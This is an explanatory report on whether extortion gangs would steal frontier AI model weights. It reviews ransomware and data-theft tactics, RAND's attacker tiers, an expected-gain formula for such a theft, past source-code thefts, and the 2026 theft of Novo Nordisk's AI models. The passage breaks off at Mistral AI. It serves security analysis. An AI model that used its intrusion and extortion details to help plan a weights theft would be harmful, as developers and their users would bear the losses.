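# Would criminal extortion groups steal frontier AI model weights, and could they make money from them?

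## What are model weights, and how do extortion groups make money?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without the company that built it. Extortion groups are criminals who break into organisations and demand money under threat of leaking, destroying or withholding their data. Until a few years ago, these groups had little to do with model weights and mostly took customer records and internal documents. But the developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) now hold weights that are very expensive to produce and small enough to fit on a few disks, and many criminals already make a living by copying files and demanding payment.

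### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A language model's software turns a piece of text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, in which the weights are the multipliers, to produce a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until those predictions are good. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, which requires the weights but doesn't require repeating the training.

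RAND (2024), the American research institute, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids paying for the training, the data collection and the research. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its layers fit together, and computing power for inference, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Many employees know the architecture, and an attacker might work it out from the weights. The price per token slightly understates the thief's costs, because the thief must also have servers large enough to load the model. Once the thief has the model running, the developer has no usage log to check or account to ban, and cannot switch the model off.

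Stolen source code, the instructions that programmers write, is less ready to use than stolen weights. It shows how a product works and perhaps where it is weak, but a rival still has to build and run something with it. Training know-how has the same limitation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training recipe helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to follow it, though a thief without them could sell it. Know-how is also harder to guard than weights, because it is scattered across documents, chat messages and people's heads, while a developer can keep its weights on a few closely monitored servers.

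Customer records are valuable to extortion groups because fraudsters can use the personal details and privacy law requires the victim company to report the loss. A file of model weights is not a list of customers. Stealing it also leaves the original in place, so the developer can keep serving its users.

### Ransomware and data-theft extortion

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can sell the victim the key. In data-theft extortion, the victim's systems keep running, but the group copies data out of the network (exfiltration) and demands payment not to publish it. Many groups do both at once. In *Ransomware Under Pressure*, Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues at Google (2026) found suspected data theft in 77% of the ransomware intrusions they analysed from 2025, up from 57% a year earlier.

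Extortion groups increasingly steal data without encrypting it. In CyberScoop's *The ransomware economy is shifting toward straight-up data extortion* (2026), a Google analyst said such theft made up around 2% of the financially motivated incidents the company observed in 2020 and more than 15% in 2025. Ransomware's share fell from 39% to 31% between 2024 and 2025. *Out of the Crypt* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, reports that attackers used encryption in 78% of extortion cases in 2025, after four years near or above 90%. At the insurer Resilience, 65% of extortion claims in the second half of 2025 involved no encryption, up from 49% in the first half, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims*.

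Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with 56% of attacks ending in encrypted data, up from 50% the year before. These firms see different victims and count different things, so the size of the shift towards pure theft is uncertain, though its direction looks fairly solid. In Google's caseload, ransomware was still about twice as common as pure theft.

GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) attributes the shift to theft partly to logistics. Encryption requires groups to maintain the tool, manage the keys and hope that the victim has no good backups, while theft requires access and a way to copy the data. That doesn't mean theft earns more, and most of its victims now refuse to pay. Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims, anticipates in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*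 (2026) that some groups may return to simpler tactics with more predictable results.

### An extortion, step by step

Extortion groups first need access to a victim's systems. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), which covers the second quarter of 2026, reports that most intrusions looked like ordinary logins. The intruders phoned staff while posing as IT support, persuaded help desks to reset passwords, or used credentials that malware had harvested earlier. One group, Silent Ransom, sent people posing as technicians into law offices to get physical access to the machines. According to the EU police agency Europol's cybercrime assessment, *IOCTA 2026* (2026), attackers also exploit unpatched software, buy access from specialist brokers, or find a willing insider.

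Once inside, the intruders move between machines using ordinary administrators' tools, look for the data the victim would least want made public, and copy it out. They favour cloud storage and common file-transfer services because the traffic blends in with normal activity. In one case cited by Unit 42, the attackers went from first access to copying data out in 39 seconds.

Operators then demand a payment, and GuidePoint Security found that they commonly set the amount using business databases such as Crunchbase or ZoomInfo. This means they are guessing what the victim can afford. Pricing the stolen data itself requires someone who understands it.

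Extortion groups negotiate mostly by adding pressure. They flood inboxes, knock websites offline, call employees and tip off journalists. They also exploit legal reporting deadlines. Unit 42 points to the American rule that gives listed companies four days to disclose a serious breach and the European one that gives 72 hours to report a loss of personal data, so a victim may have to decide whether to pay before it knows what was stolen.

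If the victim stops talking, the group posts the victim's name and data on a leak site, a web page set up for that purpose. Leak sites therefore mostly list victims who refused to pay, as Sadayappan and colleagues caution, and some groups pad them with recycled or invented victims. If the victim pays, the group promises to delete the data, but nobody can check that it does. Police who took down the LockBit ransomware group in 2024 found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. After a theft from the software company Klue in June 2026, someone reportedly paid for deletion, but a second criminal group then turned out to have victims' names and samples of the data. The group can also sell the data to a third party, whether or not the victim pays. Among Resilience's policyholders who paid to stop a leak or a sale, 30 to 40% did not get what they had paid for.

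### Who the groups are

The organised ransomware crews, many of them Russian-speaking, often run like franchises. Administrators supply the malware and the leak site and help with negotiation and money laundering, while affiliates do the break-ins and hand over a cut of the ransom. According to Europol, affiliates of Qilin, a leading brand, keep 80 to 85% of each ransom. Other crews carry out their own attacks. Cl0p, the best known of these, exploits software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about, and now mostly steals data without encrypting anything. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) attributes the big brands' investment in working decryption tools to the need to protect their reputation, since victims pay only if they expect to get their files back.

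The loose English-speaking groups care much less about this kind of reputation. Lapsus$ appeared in 2021 and broke into Microsoft, Samsung and Nvidia, among others, by tricking staff, hijacking phone numbers and recruiting insiders, until police in London arrested several members in 2022. Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters came from a similar scene. An alliance called Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters emerged in August 2025, and by May 2026 the ShinyHunters operators were distancing themselves from it, according to Unit 42. Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reports the views of Allison Nixon, a researcher who tracks the alliance and whom its members have threatened. Nixon describes hoax emergency calls that send armed police to executives' homes, constant attempts to get press coverage, and feuds and outbursts that repeatedly interfere with making money. The organised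 crews would probably treat stolen weights as goods to sell, while some members of these looser groups would see them as a trophy.

Two newer groups concentrate on theft. TeamPCP, active since at least late 2025, plants malicious code in software that other companies install. It has carried out about 20 such campaigns and tampered with more than 500 pieces of software, according to a count Unit 42 cites from Wired. The code collects cloud passwords and keys, and TeamPCP then works with ransomware and extortion operators who make money from the access. FulcrumSec, which started around September 2025, gets in by simple means. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) lists exposed credentials, unpatched applications and badly configured storage. The group's skill is in bargaining. It uses language models to analyse what it has stolen and argues for a price on that basis. It did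 so this June with the drug maker Novo Nordisk, opening with a demand of $25 million for data that it said included private AI models.

### How capable they are, on RAND's scale

RAND sorts attackers into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each tier has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the defences that would probably stop an attacker of that tier.

| Attacker tier | Rough size of one operation | Who operates at this tier | Matching defence |
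|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Lone professionals; skilled groups on untargeted or low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
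| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Criminals belong in the second and third rows. A well-known gang counts as OC3 when it makes a serious effort against one company, and as OC2 when it tries one technique on a thousand companies. By these definitions, a developer at SL3 should be able to stop a serious criminal attempt, but a developer at SL2 can't count on doing so. RAND puts insiders in the same tier as the gangs, so a group that recruits employees, as Lapsus$ did, combines two threats that RAND already rates as serious separately. RAND estimates what each tier can do in a single operation, so if many groups try, the chance that one of them succeeds is higher.

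OC3's $1 million budget ceiling looks large compared with a typical ransom payment. Among Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, the median payment was $400,000 and the average was just over $1 million. A gang that spent the full $1 million on one AI developer would need the equivalent of two and a half median payments to break even.

### The ledger of criminal gain

Whether a theft of weights is worth attempting comes down to a sum. Write E for the expected gain to the group:

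E = p × (R + S + U + F) − C − A

- p is the chance that the group reaches the weights and gets a complete, usable copy out.
- R is the ransom from the developer, marked down for the likelihood that it refuses to pay.
- S is the sale price, which might come from a rival company or a state.
- U is the value of using the model themselves, over and above what they already get from stolen accounts or from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.
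- F, for fame, is whatever the group gains in status, attention or disruption.
- C is the cost in people, tools, storage and time, which the group bears whether or not it succeeds.
- A is the risk of arrest: the chance of getting caught multiplied by what prison and seized money would cost the members.

The realistic total is smaller than the sum of the four gains in the bracket, because a group more or less has to choose among them. Publishing the weights for fame destroys the ransom and the sale, since nobody pays for a private copy of a file that is free online. Neither a buyer who wants the only stolen copy nor a developer who pays for deletion can check that the thief has not sold another copy.

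The cost term also includes the income a group gives up from other victims while it works on this one. *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (Coveware, 2026) reviews campaigns that used a single vendor's flaw to reach hundreds of companies at once, and even those now earn less than they did. Three-quarters of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026 involved organisations with between 11 and 10,000 employees, most of them presumably much easier to attack than a frontier developer. For a rational gang, E has to exceed what the gang would earn from victims like these in the same months, so a positive E is not enough.

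## What have extortion groups done with stolen source code?

Extortion groups were stealing source code years before frontier weights became an obvious target. Like weights, source code is expensive to produce and keep secret, can be copied by intruders in a few days, and is useful to hardly anyone except its owner and the owner's competitors. In seven well-known thefts between 2021 and 2026, the thieves asked for as much as $28 million, but no outsider has confirmed a payment or a sale in any of them.

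### Lapsus$ against Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft

The fullest official account of Lapsus$ is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, did not name most victims, but the news stories cited in its footnotes identify them.

In February 2022 Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, whose chips run most large AI models. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*, the group claimed it had spent more than a week on the company's servers and copied at least 1 terabyte of data. It leaked the source code of DLSS, Nvidia's software for sharpening game images with AI, and said it also held schematics and the code for drivers and firmware. Nvidia confirmed that an intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information, but found no evidence of ransomware.

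Lapsus$ did not ask for money in its public demands. It threatened to leak a folder of hardware files unless Nvidia removed a limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining on its RTX 30-series gaming cards. Packet Storm's *Cybercriminals Who Breached Nvidia Issue One Of The Most Unusual Demands Ever* quotes the group's message, "We decided to help mining and gaming community". The group then also demanded that Nvidia make its Windows, macOS and Linux drivers open source "from now on and forever", as quoted in ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. It gave the company until the end of that week.

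After Nvidia refused, the group sought money instead, offering to sell a way around the limiter for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board reports that nobody knows whether the group earned anything. Engadget's *Teen GTA 6 hacker sentenced to an indefinite hospitalization* also mentions a $4 million ransom in connection with Nvidia and the British phone company BT/EE. That demand was probably aimed at the phone company, since the board lists a $4 million demand, sent by text message, against a telecommunications provider.

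The limiter demand was strange, but it had practical advantages for a group that wanted an audience. Nvidia could comply only in public, so the group would have known at once whether it had succeeded. It would also have had no ransom to launder. A group holding an AI developer's files could make a similar demand, such as the open release of a model.

Lapsus$ published about 150 gigabytes (GB) of the 1 TB it claimed to have. The rest may never have existed, or the group may have kept it. *Nvidia Hacked* (2022), by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, treated the stolen material as a national security matter. If so, a state might have paid well for it. But the board received no evidence that Lapsus$ was affiliated with any state, and the only sale offer the board describes in this case is for the limiter bypass.

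In March, Lapsus$ put 190 GB of Samsung's source code online as a torrent, a file-sharing format that lets anyone download a copy and pass it on. It did the same with about 37 GB from Microsoft, covering more than 250 projects. The board lists no ransom demand that clearly concerns either company. Lapsus$ had no leak site. It announced its victims on the messaging service Telegram and, according to Tenable's *Brazen, Unsophisticated and Illogical*, often asked followers there whose data to release next. The board, citing Microsoft's own account among others, describes an attack in which the intruders boasted of their access while still copying files, which led the victim to cut them off.

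### Three game studios

On 9 February 2021, CD Projekt Red, the Polish studio behind *The Witcher* and *Cyberpunk 2077*, disclosed a ransomware attack. The attackers, whom researchers identified as the HelloKitty group, had encrypted its servers and copied its source code along with legal, accounting and personnel documents. Wallace reprints the ransom note in *CD Projekt Red’s stolen data has reportedly been sold*. In it, the attackers accepted that the studio could probably restore its servers from backups, so they threatened to sell or leak the code and send the documents to games journalists unless the studio made contact within 48 hours.

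After CD Projekt refused to negotiate, the group put the source code up for auction on a criminal forum. *Hackers claim to have sold Cyberpunk 2077, Witcher 3 source code* (Batchelor) reports that bidding started at $1 million and rose in steps of $500,000, with an option to buy immediately for $7 million. Within days the sellers withdrew the listing. They said they had accepted an offer from outside the forum, on condition that nobody distributed the code any further. They named neither a buyer nor a price, and the only evidence of the sale is their own post.

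Later events make the sale look doubtful. By mid-March, a site that the security firm Emsisoft believed to be HelloKitty's was offering passwords to the CD Projekt files at $10,000 each, supposedly for charity (Behr, 2021, *CD Projekt Red Game Data to be Sold in 'Charity' Auction*). At the end of May, the Payload Bin leak site, run by a different gang previously called Babuk, announced that it would release the code. Dissent (2021), in *Babuk re-organizes as Payload Bin, offers its first leak*, asked what had become of the sale with "no further distribution". By June, people either had cracked the passwords or were passing them around, and anyone who wanted the code could apparently get it, according to PC Gamer's *CD Projekt confirms stolen source code is being circulated online* (2021).

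The sellers may have received no bids and invented a buyer to save face, or someone may have paid for exclusive ownership and been cheated out of it within about five weeks. The first explanation seems slightly more likely, but the second fits the facts nearly as well, and either would discourage future buyers.

Hackers stole source code from Electronic Arts (EA), the American publisher of the FIFA football games, in June 2021. The Record's *Hackers leak full EA data after failed extortion attempt* reports that, by the hackers' own account, they bought login cookies for EA's internal chat on a criminal marketplace, posed as an employee and persuaded an IT support worker to let them onto the network. They then downloaded more than 780 GB, including the code for FIFA 21. Other reports put the size at about 750 GB, probably because they measure the compressed files. EA first said the hackers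 had taken a "limited amount" of code and tools.

The hackers who stole EA's source code first tried to sell it, advertising the files on a criminal forum on 10 June for $28 million. After finding no buyer, they tried to extort an undisclosed sum from EA, but they were so poorly placed to do this that they asked a news outlet to pass on the message, according to TechRadar's *Hackers ditch FIFA 21 secrets online after failed extortion attempt*. EA refused. The hackers released a 1.3 GB sample on 14 July and everything else on 26 July.

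In September 2022, Arion Kurtaj, a British teenager and Lapsus$ member, broke into Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto* (GTA). He used an Amazon Firestick (a TV streaming device), a phone, a keyboard and a mouse, according to Communications of the ACM's *Autistic Teen/Elite Cybercriminal Sentenced to Life in a Secure Hospital*. On the company's chat system, he told staff that he would start releasing the source code of the unreleased GTA VI unless Rockstar contacted him. More than 90 clips of the game then appeared on a fan forum, where the hacker wrote of "looking to negotiate a deal". According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the thieves offered the code of one well-known game for $10,000 or more and said that the other stolen games were not for sale. That game was GTA V, whose code a hacker was selling on Telegram that year.

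The GTA V code stayed out of public view for 15 months. On Christmas Eve 2023, someone using the name Phil posted links to it on Telegram, along with files from two other Rockstar projects. SC Magazine reported that the accompanying message suggested the leak was revenge for Kurtaj's sentence, an indefinite hospital order. Abrams reported for the news site BleepingComputer that the leaker gave a different motive to vx-underground, a group that collects malware and related material. The leaker said they had received the code in August 2023 and published it because scammers were selling fake copies to people who modify the game.

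### Grafana Labs

The most recent case involves a much more experienced extortion group. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, describes the attack in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). On 11 May 2026, malicious code that attackers had inserted into TanStack, a set of widely used programming tools, ran on Grafana's machines and leaked credentials. The company replaced the credentials it thought were exposed but missed one. Three days later, an intruder used it to start copying all of Grafana's code repositories, and an extortion demand followed on 15 May. Grafana refused to pay, citing the FBI's advice, and has not published the sum demanded.

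Most of Grafana Labs' code is public, and The Next Web's *Grafana Labs refuses ransom after hackers steal already-open-source code* called the threat "performative" because anyone could already download the code. That slightly overstates the case, because the company also kept private repositories for internal tools and some features of its paid cloud service, and the thieves took business contacts and internal notes as well. It is unclear whether they ever published the private code.

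The group behind the demand, CoinbaseCartel, steals data without encrypting anything. It had tried to extort more than 100 companies since September 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Grafana Labs Refuses to Pay Ransom After Codebase Theft*, which is roughly a dozen a month. At that rate, each demand takes very little effort, and the group doesn't need to believe that a particular file is valuable. An extortion group that came across model weights during its usual thefts would very likely demand money for them too, whether or not it had a plan for using them.

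### Outcomes

| Victim | What the thieves took | What they asked for | Payment or sale | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD Projekt Red, February 2021 | Code for several games, internal documents | Ransom of unknown size; auction from $1 million, or $7 million at once; later $10,000 per password | Company refused; sellers claimed a private sale, with no proof | Code in open circulation by June 2021 |
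| Electronic Arts, June 2021 | About 780 GB, including FIFA 21 | $28 million from any buyer; then an undisclosed sum from EA | No buyer; EA refused | 1.3 GB sample, then the full set, July 2021 |
| Nvidia, February 2022 | 1 TB, by the group's claim | No mining limiter, open-source drivers; $1 million for a bypass | Nvidia refused; bypass sales unknown | About 150 GB |
| Samsung, March 2022 | 190 GB | No known demand | None known | 190 GB |
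| Microsoft, March 2022 | About 37 GB, over 250 projects | No known demand | None known | About 37 GB |
| Rockstar Games, September 2022 | GTA VI footage, GTA V code | A "deal" of unknown size; $10,000 or more for one game's code | None known | Over 90 clips at once; GTA V code in December 2023 |
| Grafana Labs, May 2026 | All code repositories, mostly public already | Undisclosed sum | Company refused | No known publication |

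Sources disagree on the password's price in the CD Projekt row. Emsisoft gave it as $10,000, but Video Games Chronicle's *CD Projekt warns leaked stolen data may include employee details* cites a text file offering the password for a $10 donation. The price may have fallen by then, or the $10 figure may be missing three zeros.

### Why the code was so hard to sell

Asking prices for stolen source code collapsed when thieves tried to sell it. The price of CD Projekt's code fell from $7 million to $10,000 per password in about five weeks, and the code was free by the summer. The price of EA's code fell from $28 million to nothing in under seven weeks. Although GTA V belongs to one of the most profitable series in entertainment, its code was offered for sale starting at $10,000.

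Most criminals had no use for stolen game code. The Record attributes the lack of buyers for EA's code to other gangs' preference for personal and financial data. Rival studios could have used the code, but as Behr points out, a company that released a game built on stolen code could expect a lawsuit. The remaining potential buyers are hobbyists who modify games, people who write cheats, and attackers looking for security holes, and few of them have a million dollars to spend.

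Even a buyer with money had to trust that the file was genuine and that the seller wouldn't sell it again. Swindlers in the GTA V scene exploited doubt about whether files were genuine, and CD Projekt's supposed buyer, if there was one, had no protection against resale. Stolen weights would be easier to check, since a buyer could run the model and compare its answers with those of the real service, but the seller still couldn't guarantee exclusivity.

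Extortion groups may have made so little from stolen source code partly because they were incompetent. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Lapsus$ demanded payments "while rarely following up", and that some attackers grabbed files in a hurry and missed more valuable ones. EA's hackers had no working way to contact the company they were trying to extort. A patient group that understood what it had stolen and approached a few buyers privately might have done better. But HelloKitty ran an auction with a reserve price and a deadline, and CoinbaseCartel had made scores of demands before it targeted Grafana, and neither is known to have earned anything from the code.

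### Deals that nobody sees

All of this evidence comes from thefts that became public, often because the extortion failed. A company that pays promptly may never appear on a leak site. Someone who buys a rival's stolen code has good reason to keep quiet, and so does the seller. The lack of a confirmed deal in these seven cases is therefore weaker evidence of a low success rate than it seems.

Leaving out the disputed CD Projekt case, six thefts have no known deal. A rough calculation shows that these six can't rule out a high success rate unless deals are hard to hide. Suppose half of all source-code thefts ended in a quiet payment or sale, every failure became public, and one deal in five eventually did. Deals would then make up one in six publicly known cases, and six cases in a row without one would happen about a third of the time. If half of all deals became public, deals would make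 up a third of known cases, and the same run would happen only about 9% of the time.

The FBI, which had investigated Lapsus$, told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it was not aware of the group selling stolen data and had found no evidence that anyone had paid it a ransom. This is somewhat stronger evidence than a lack of press reports, but the FBI may not have known about payments that victims kept from the police. Other experts told the board that some Lapsus$ victims had paid. The board doesn't specify what data those victims were protecting, so the payments may have had nothing to do with source code.

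If the leaker's account is true, at least one copy of the stolen GTA V code had changed hands privately four months before the public saw it, and nobody knows how many others had or at what price. The fake copies also suggest real demand, though perhaps only among hobbyists. Small private sales of stolen code probably happen. A multimillion-dollar sale is less plausible, because the EA hackers openly advertised stolen code at that price and ended up giving the files away.

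### What the leaks cost the victims

EA said that it expected no effect on its games or its business. Rockstar said that recovering from its hack took $5 million and thousands of hours of staff time. At Kurtaj's sentencing, the defence argued that the hack had done no serious harm, since the GTA VI trailer drew 128 million views in its first four days. Rockstar still had to pay for the clean-up, but the views suggest that the leak had not put players off.

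CD Projekt suffered the most visible harm, mainly from the encryption. Most of its employees could not use their workstations for two weeks, according to South China Morning Post's *Cyberpunk 2077*, and the studio delayed a badly needed update to the game. It also postponed its annual earnings report from 30 March to 19 April. The leaked files may have included details of current and former staff.

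Almost all of Grafana's costs were for labour. It froze non-critical code changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze eight days later. Meanwhile, its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering, audited 280 applications connected to its code and carried out thousands of reviews. Mandiant, the security firm it hired to check the work, found no evidence that anyone had altered the code.

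A company has to do most of this work as soon as it discovers an intruder, whether or not it pays the ransom. Paying can only prevent the harm from publication, which looks small in these cases. None of the accounts describes a competitor building a product on the leaked code or customers leaving because of the leak.

The clearest damage from publication came from other material stolen with the code. Nvidia's leaked files included login details for more than 71,000 employees and two code-signing certificates, which software makers use to prove that a program is theirs. Criminals used the certificates to sign malware so that it looked like Nvidia's software. According to Video Games Chronicle, the CD Projekt thieves also released development kits for the PlayStation, Xbox and Switch consoles, which exposed other companies' secrets. A file of model weights contains no certificates or staff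 logins, so if a group threatened to publish only the weights, the developer would have to consider what strangers could do with the model.

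## Have extortion groups already stolen AI models or AI companies' code?

Criminals say they have stolen AI models from a drug company and source code from an AI developer, and in 2026 they tried to sell both. In June, FulcrumSec, the group that uses language models to argue for its ransoms, said it had taken 33 trained models from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic. In May, TeamPCP, which plants malicious code in other companies' software, offered code from the French AI developer Mistral AI for $25,000. In March, thieves took data from Mercor, a contractor that supplies training data to several frontier developers. None of these thefts is known to have included a frontier model's weights or to have earned the thieves any money.

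### How FulcrumSec reached Novo Nordisk's models

In DataBreaches.net's *FulcrumSec Leaks Novo Nordisk Data After $25M Demand Goes Unpaid*, FulcrumSec says it got into Novo Nordisk's systems through a developer's careless mistake. It says that in March 2026, on an obscure part of the company's website, it found an access token, which works like a password, in code that every visitor's browser downloads. The token was for GitHub, where many companies keep their source code. FulcrumSec says it copied the repositories that the token opened, searched them for more passwords, used those to enter other systems, and then searched those systems too. The HIPAA Journal's *Hackers Claim Responsibility for Novo Nordisk Cyberattack* describes a second entry point of the same kind, in an application that a different team ran.

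FulcrumSec said Novo Nordisk's security staff spotted it in the company's GitHub accounts after about two weeks and in the company's Microsoft cloud after three, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. But the group told DataBreaches.net that it was still finding working passwords weeks after the company had shut off the first token. It also said that nobody noticed it in the company's accounts on Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models, until it contacted the company.

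The 33 models and 75 datasets in those Hugging Face accounts made up 1.06 terabytes (TB) of the 1.3 TB haul. Nothing in the group's story suggests that it set out to steal AI models, or that the models had any special protection. It presumably reached them as it reached everything else, with a credential it found along the way.

### The demand, the refusal and the search for a buyer

FulcrumSec wrote to Novo Nordisk's executives on 1 June. Claims Journal's *Hacking Group Claims Major Hack of Novo Nordisk And Attempted Extortion*, which carries a Reuters report, gives the group's version of what followed. On 3 June someone replied from a random Proton Mail address and proved they represented the company by asking for files that only it would know about. The group wanted $25 million. Novo Nordisk announced the breach on 11 June and stopped replying. FulcrumSec complained that the company had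 kept it talking for several weeks while preparing the announcement, but by the group's own dates the talks lasted eight days.

The group then offered to hold back the personal details of about 556,000 people, most of them investigators at the clinical research firm IQVIA, if the company would at least give a final answer. Novo Nordisk answered that it would not pay, according to Information Age, and by 16 June FulcrumSec had put 264 gigabytes (GB) on its leak site. By then the company had already told the public and the authorities about the breach, so paying could not have kept the theft secret. It would have bought only a promise about the remaining files.

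That first release contained source code, drug compounds and manufacturing information, but little of the AI material. FulcrumSec included three of the models as samples, but wrote that "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads" and that it would need time to consult enough experts to learn how powerful they were and how much competitors would want them. Uren reports that the group said a team of AI agents had analysed the models, and that it believed the stolen data as a whole could save a competitor three to five years of development.

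FulcrumSec normally justifies its price by analyzing the stolen data, but here it couldn't do that for about four-fifths of the data by size. The $25 million may have been a fair price for the drug recipes or an arbitrary figure, but it was not a valuation of the models.

After the refusal, FulcrumSec told Reuters that it was "exploring private sales" of some of the drug data and other internal files. The HIPAA Journal reported that the group wanted a private buyer for the bulk of the data, about 1.05 TB that it had not yet released. But in the same exchange with Reuters, FulcrumSec said it would rather not sell at all, because publishing stolen data does more to discourage the next victim from refusing.

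FulcrumSec eventually published a second release, which by its own count held 30 models and 70 datasets, about 1.05 TB in all, according to a summary of GovInfoSecurity's report by Paubox, an email security company. With the three samples, that makes the 33 models the group had first claimed. FulcrumSec said it had received "a good deal of interest" from Chinese buyers but had decided, after talking to friends, that it would rather give the data away than let a laboratory in Suzhou "skip a decade of R&D for a few million dollars".

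The only evidence for those buyers is the group's own word. The group had also raised its estimate of the time a competitor would save, which was three to five years in June and had become a decade. HelloKitty's private sale of CD Projekt's code was likewise known only from the seller's announcement. A gang that had failed to find a buyer would have good reason to claim it had one. But a few million dollars is a believable offer for research data that a buyer can inspect but cannot openly admit to owning, and it is far below the ransom demand.

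If the offers were real, FulcrumSec gave up a sale price (S) of a few million dollars to protect its bargaining position with future victims, in the hope of a larger ransom (R) from one of them. Few single thefts would justify this, but a group that plans dozens of extortions might think it worthwhile. Concern for its bargaining position would also help to explain why the group gave away the models but said it would withhold the records of patients, employees and doctors, along with data on factory machinery, under what it called a "harm-reduction strategy". Publishing the models hurt the company without making the group look dangerous to patients.

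### What Novo Nordisk has confirmed

Most of the details above come from the thieves. Novo Nordisk (2026) confirmed on 11 June that an intruder had got into a limited number of internal systems and copied non-public data, including personal data. Its announcement did not mention AI models.

| Point | Confirmed by Novo Nordisk | Claimed by FulcrumSec |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Unauthorised access to a limited number of internal IT systems | About two and a half months inside, with access to hundreds of systems |
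| Data copied | Non-public data, including coded records from clinical trials and contact details of health professionals | 1.3 TB in more than 700,000 files |
| AI models | Neither confirmed nor denied | 33 trained models and 75 datasets |
| Ransom | No mention in its announcement | $25 million, refused |
| Effects | Some systems offline for a time; core operations kept running | Three to five years of work saved for a competitor |

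FulcrumSec very likely did steal some AI models, although Reuters could not immediately verify the first batch of files. Thomas Willkan, head of research at the security firm Lab-1, who has followed the group closely, told Reuters that it is "usually quite legit" in both its abilities and its claims. The long file list and published samples also support its claim, and inventing a terabyte of models would damage the credibility it needs to extort victims. The quality of the models is less certain, because the published estimates of their worth come from the group itself or from commentators relying on its inventory.

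Press reports differ slightly on how much was stolen. The HIPAA Journal reports more than 30 models and 73 datasets, while *Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk Confirms Security Incident After $25M Hacker Demand* (Jungco, 2026) repeats a mid-June count of 30 models and 70 datasets. These differences are too small to cast much doubt on the theft.

A second hacker, calling themselves TheUSERS007, told DataBreaches.net that they had separately broken into Novo Nordisk between 5 and 7 June, and demanded $50 million. pharmaphorum's *Hacking ring seeks to extort Novo Nordisk after cyberattack* reports that this attack supposedly focused on AI assets, and that the company had not acknowledged it. The hacker credited the break-in to "venomware", described as a self-learning AI engine, which sounds more like advertising than a real tool. FulcrumSec, however, suggested that the rival claim might be genuine.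 Fierce Pharma's *Novo security breach claimed by hacking groups seeking multi-million-dollar ransoms* reports that Novo Nordisk paid neither demand.

Press reports may have confused the two thefts. Paganini (2026), in *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data*, attributes to FulcrumSec an inventory that includes a single 16.7 GB model for text, images and gene-activity data, logs from 113 training runs and about 53 GB of packaged software. The inventory totals roughly 70 GB and does not resemble the 33 models and 75 datasets from Hugging Face. It would fit better with the second, smaller theft. If so, two criminal groups targeted the same company's AI models within a few months, and both demanded eight-figure sums.

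### Why these were not frontier models

Novo Nordisk's models do narrow scientific jobs, and none of them would draft a phishing email or write a program. The first of the three samples is a chemical language model, a type that typically learns from molecules written as strings of letters and symbols. The second works on pictures of cells. The third, which the company built for its own internal data, handles chemicals and peptides, which are short chains of amino acids such as semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic.

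The models were also fairly small. Jungco cites a figure of 494 GB for the group's cell painting images, which are microscope pictures of dyed cells that software uses to measure how a drug changes them. That leaves about 550 GB of the 1.05 TB for the 30 models and the remaining datasets combined.

A specialised model is hard to sell for the same reason that FulcrumSec found it hard to understand. A buyer needs chemists, laboratories and probably its own data before the model is worth anything, so the only potential buyers are other drug companies and research institutes. They do have money, and they could use a stolen model fairly discreetly, because a laboratory could test a compound the model suggested and pass it off as a chemist's idea.

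Thieves would avoid most of this difficulty with a stolen frontier model, because anyone who managed to run it could see what it was worth and use it.

The security firm Ransomnews, quoted by Paganini, argued that a trained model, unlike a stolen customer database, "does not lose value when it leaks". A leaked model stays useful to a laboratory, but its price falls once the file is free to download.

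The Novo Nordisk case is good evidence of what an extortion group does with stolen models. The group asked for a ransom, then looked for a buyer, and then published. The case is weak evidence about whether such a group could steal a frontier model, because Novo Nordisk kept its models in ordinary online accounts and, if the group is right, didn't notice when someone copied them.

### TeamPCP and Mistral AI's code

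Mistral AI is a better comparison in one respect, because its business is building large language models. It publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download and keeps others closed. It was affected by the same TanStack attack that led to the theft of Grafana's code in May 2026.

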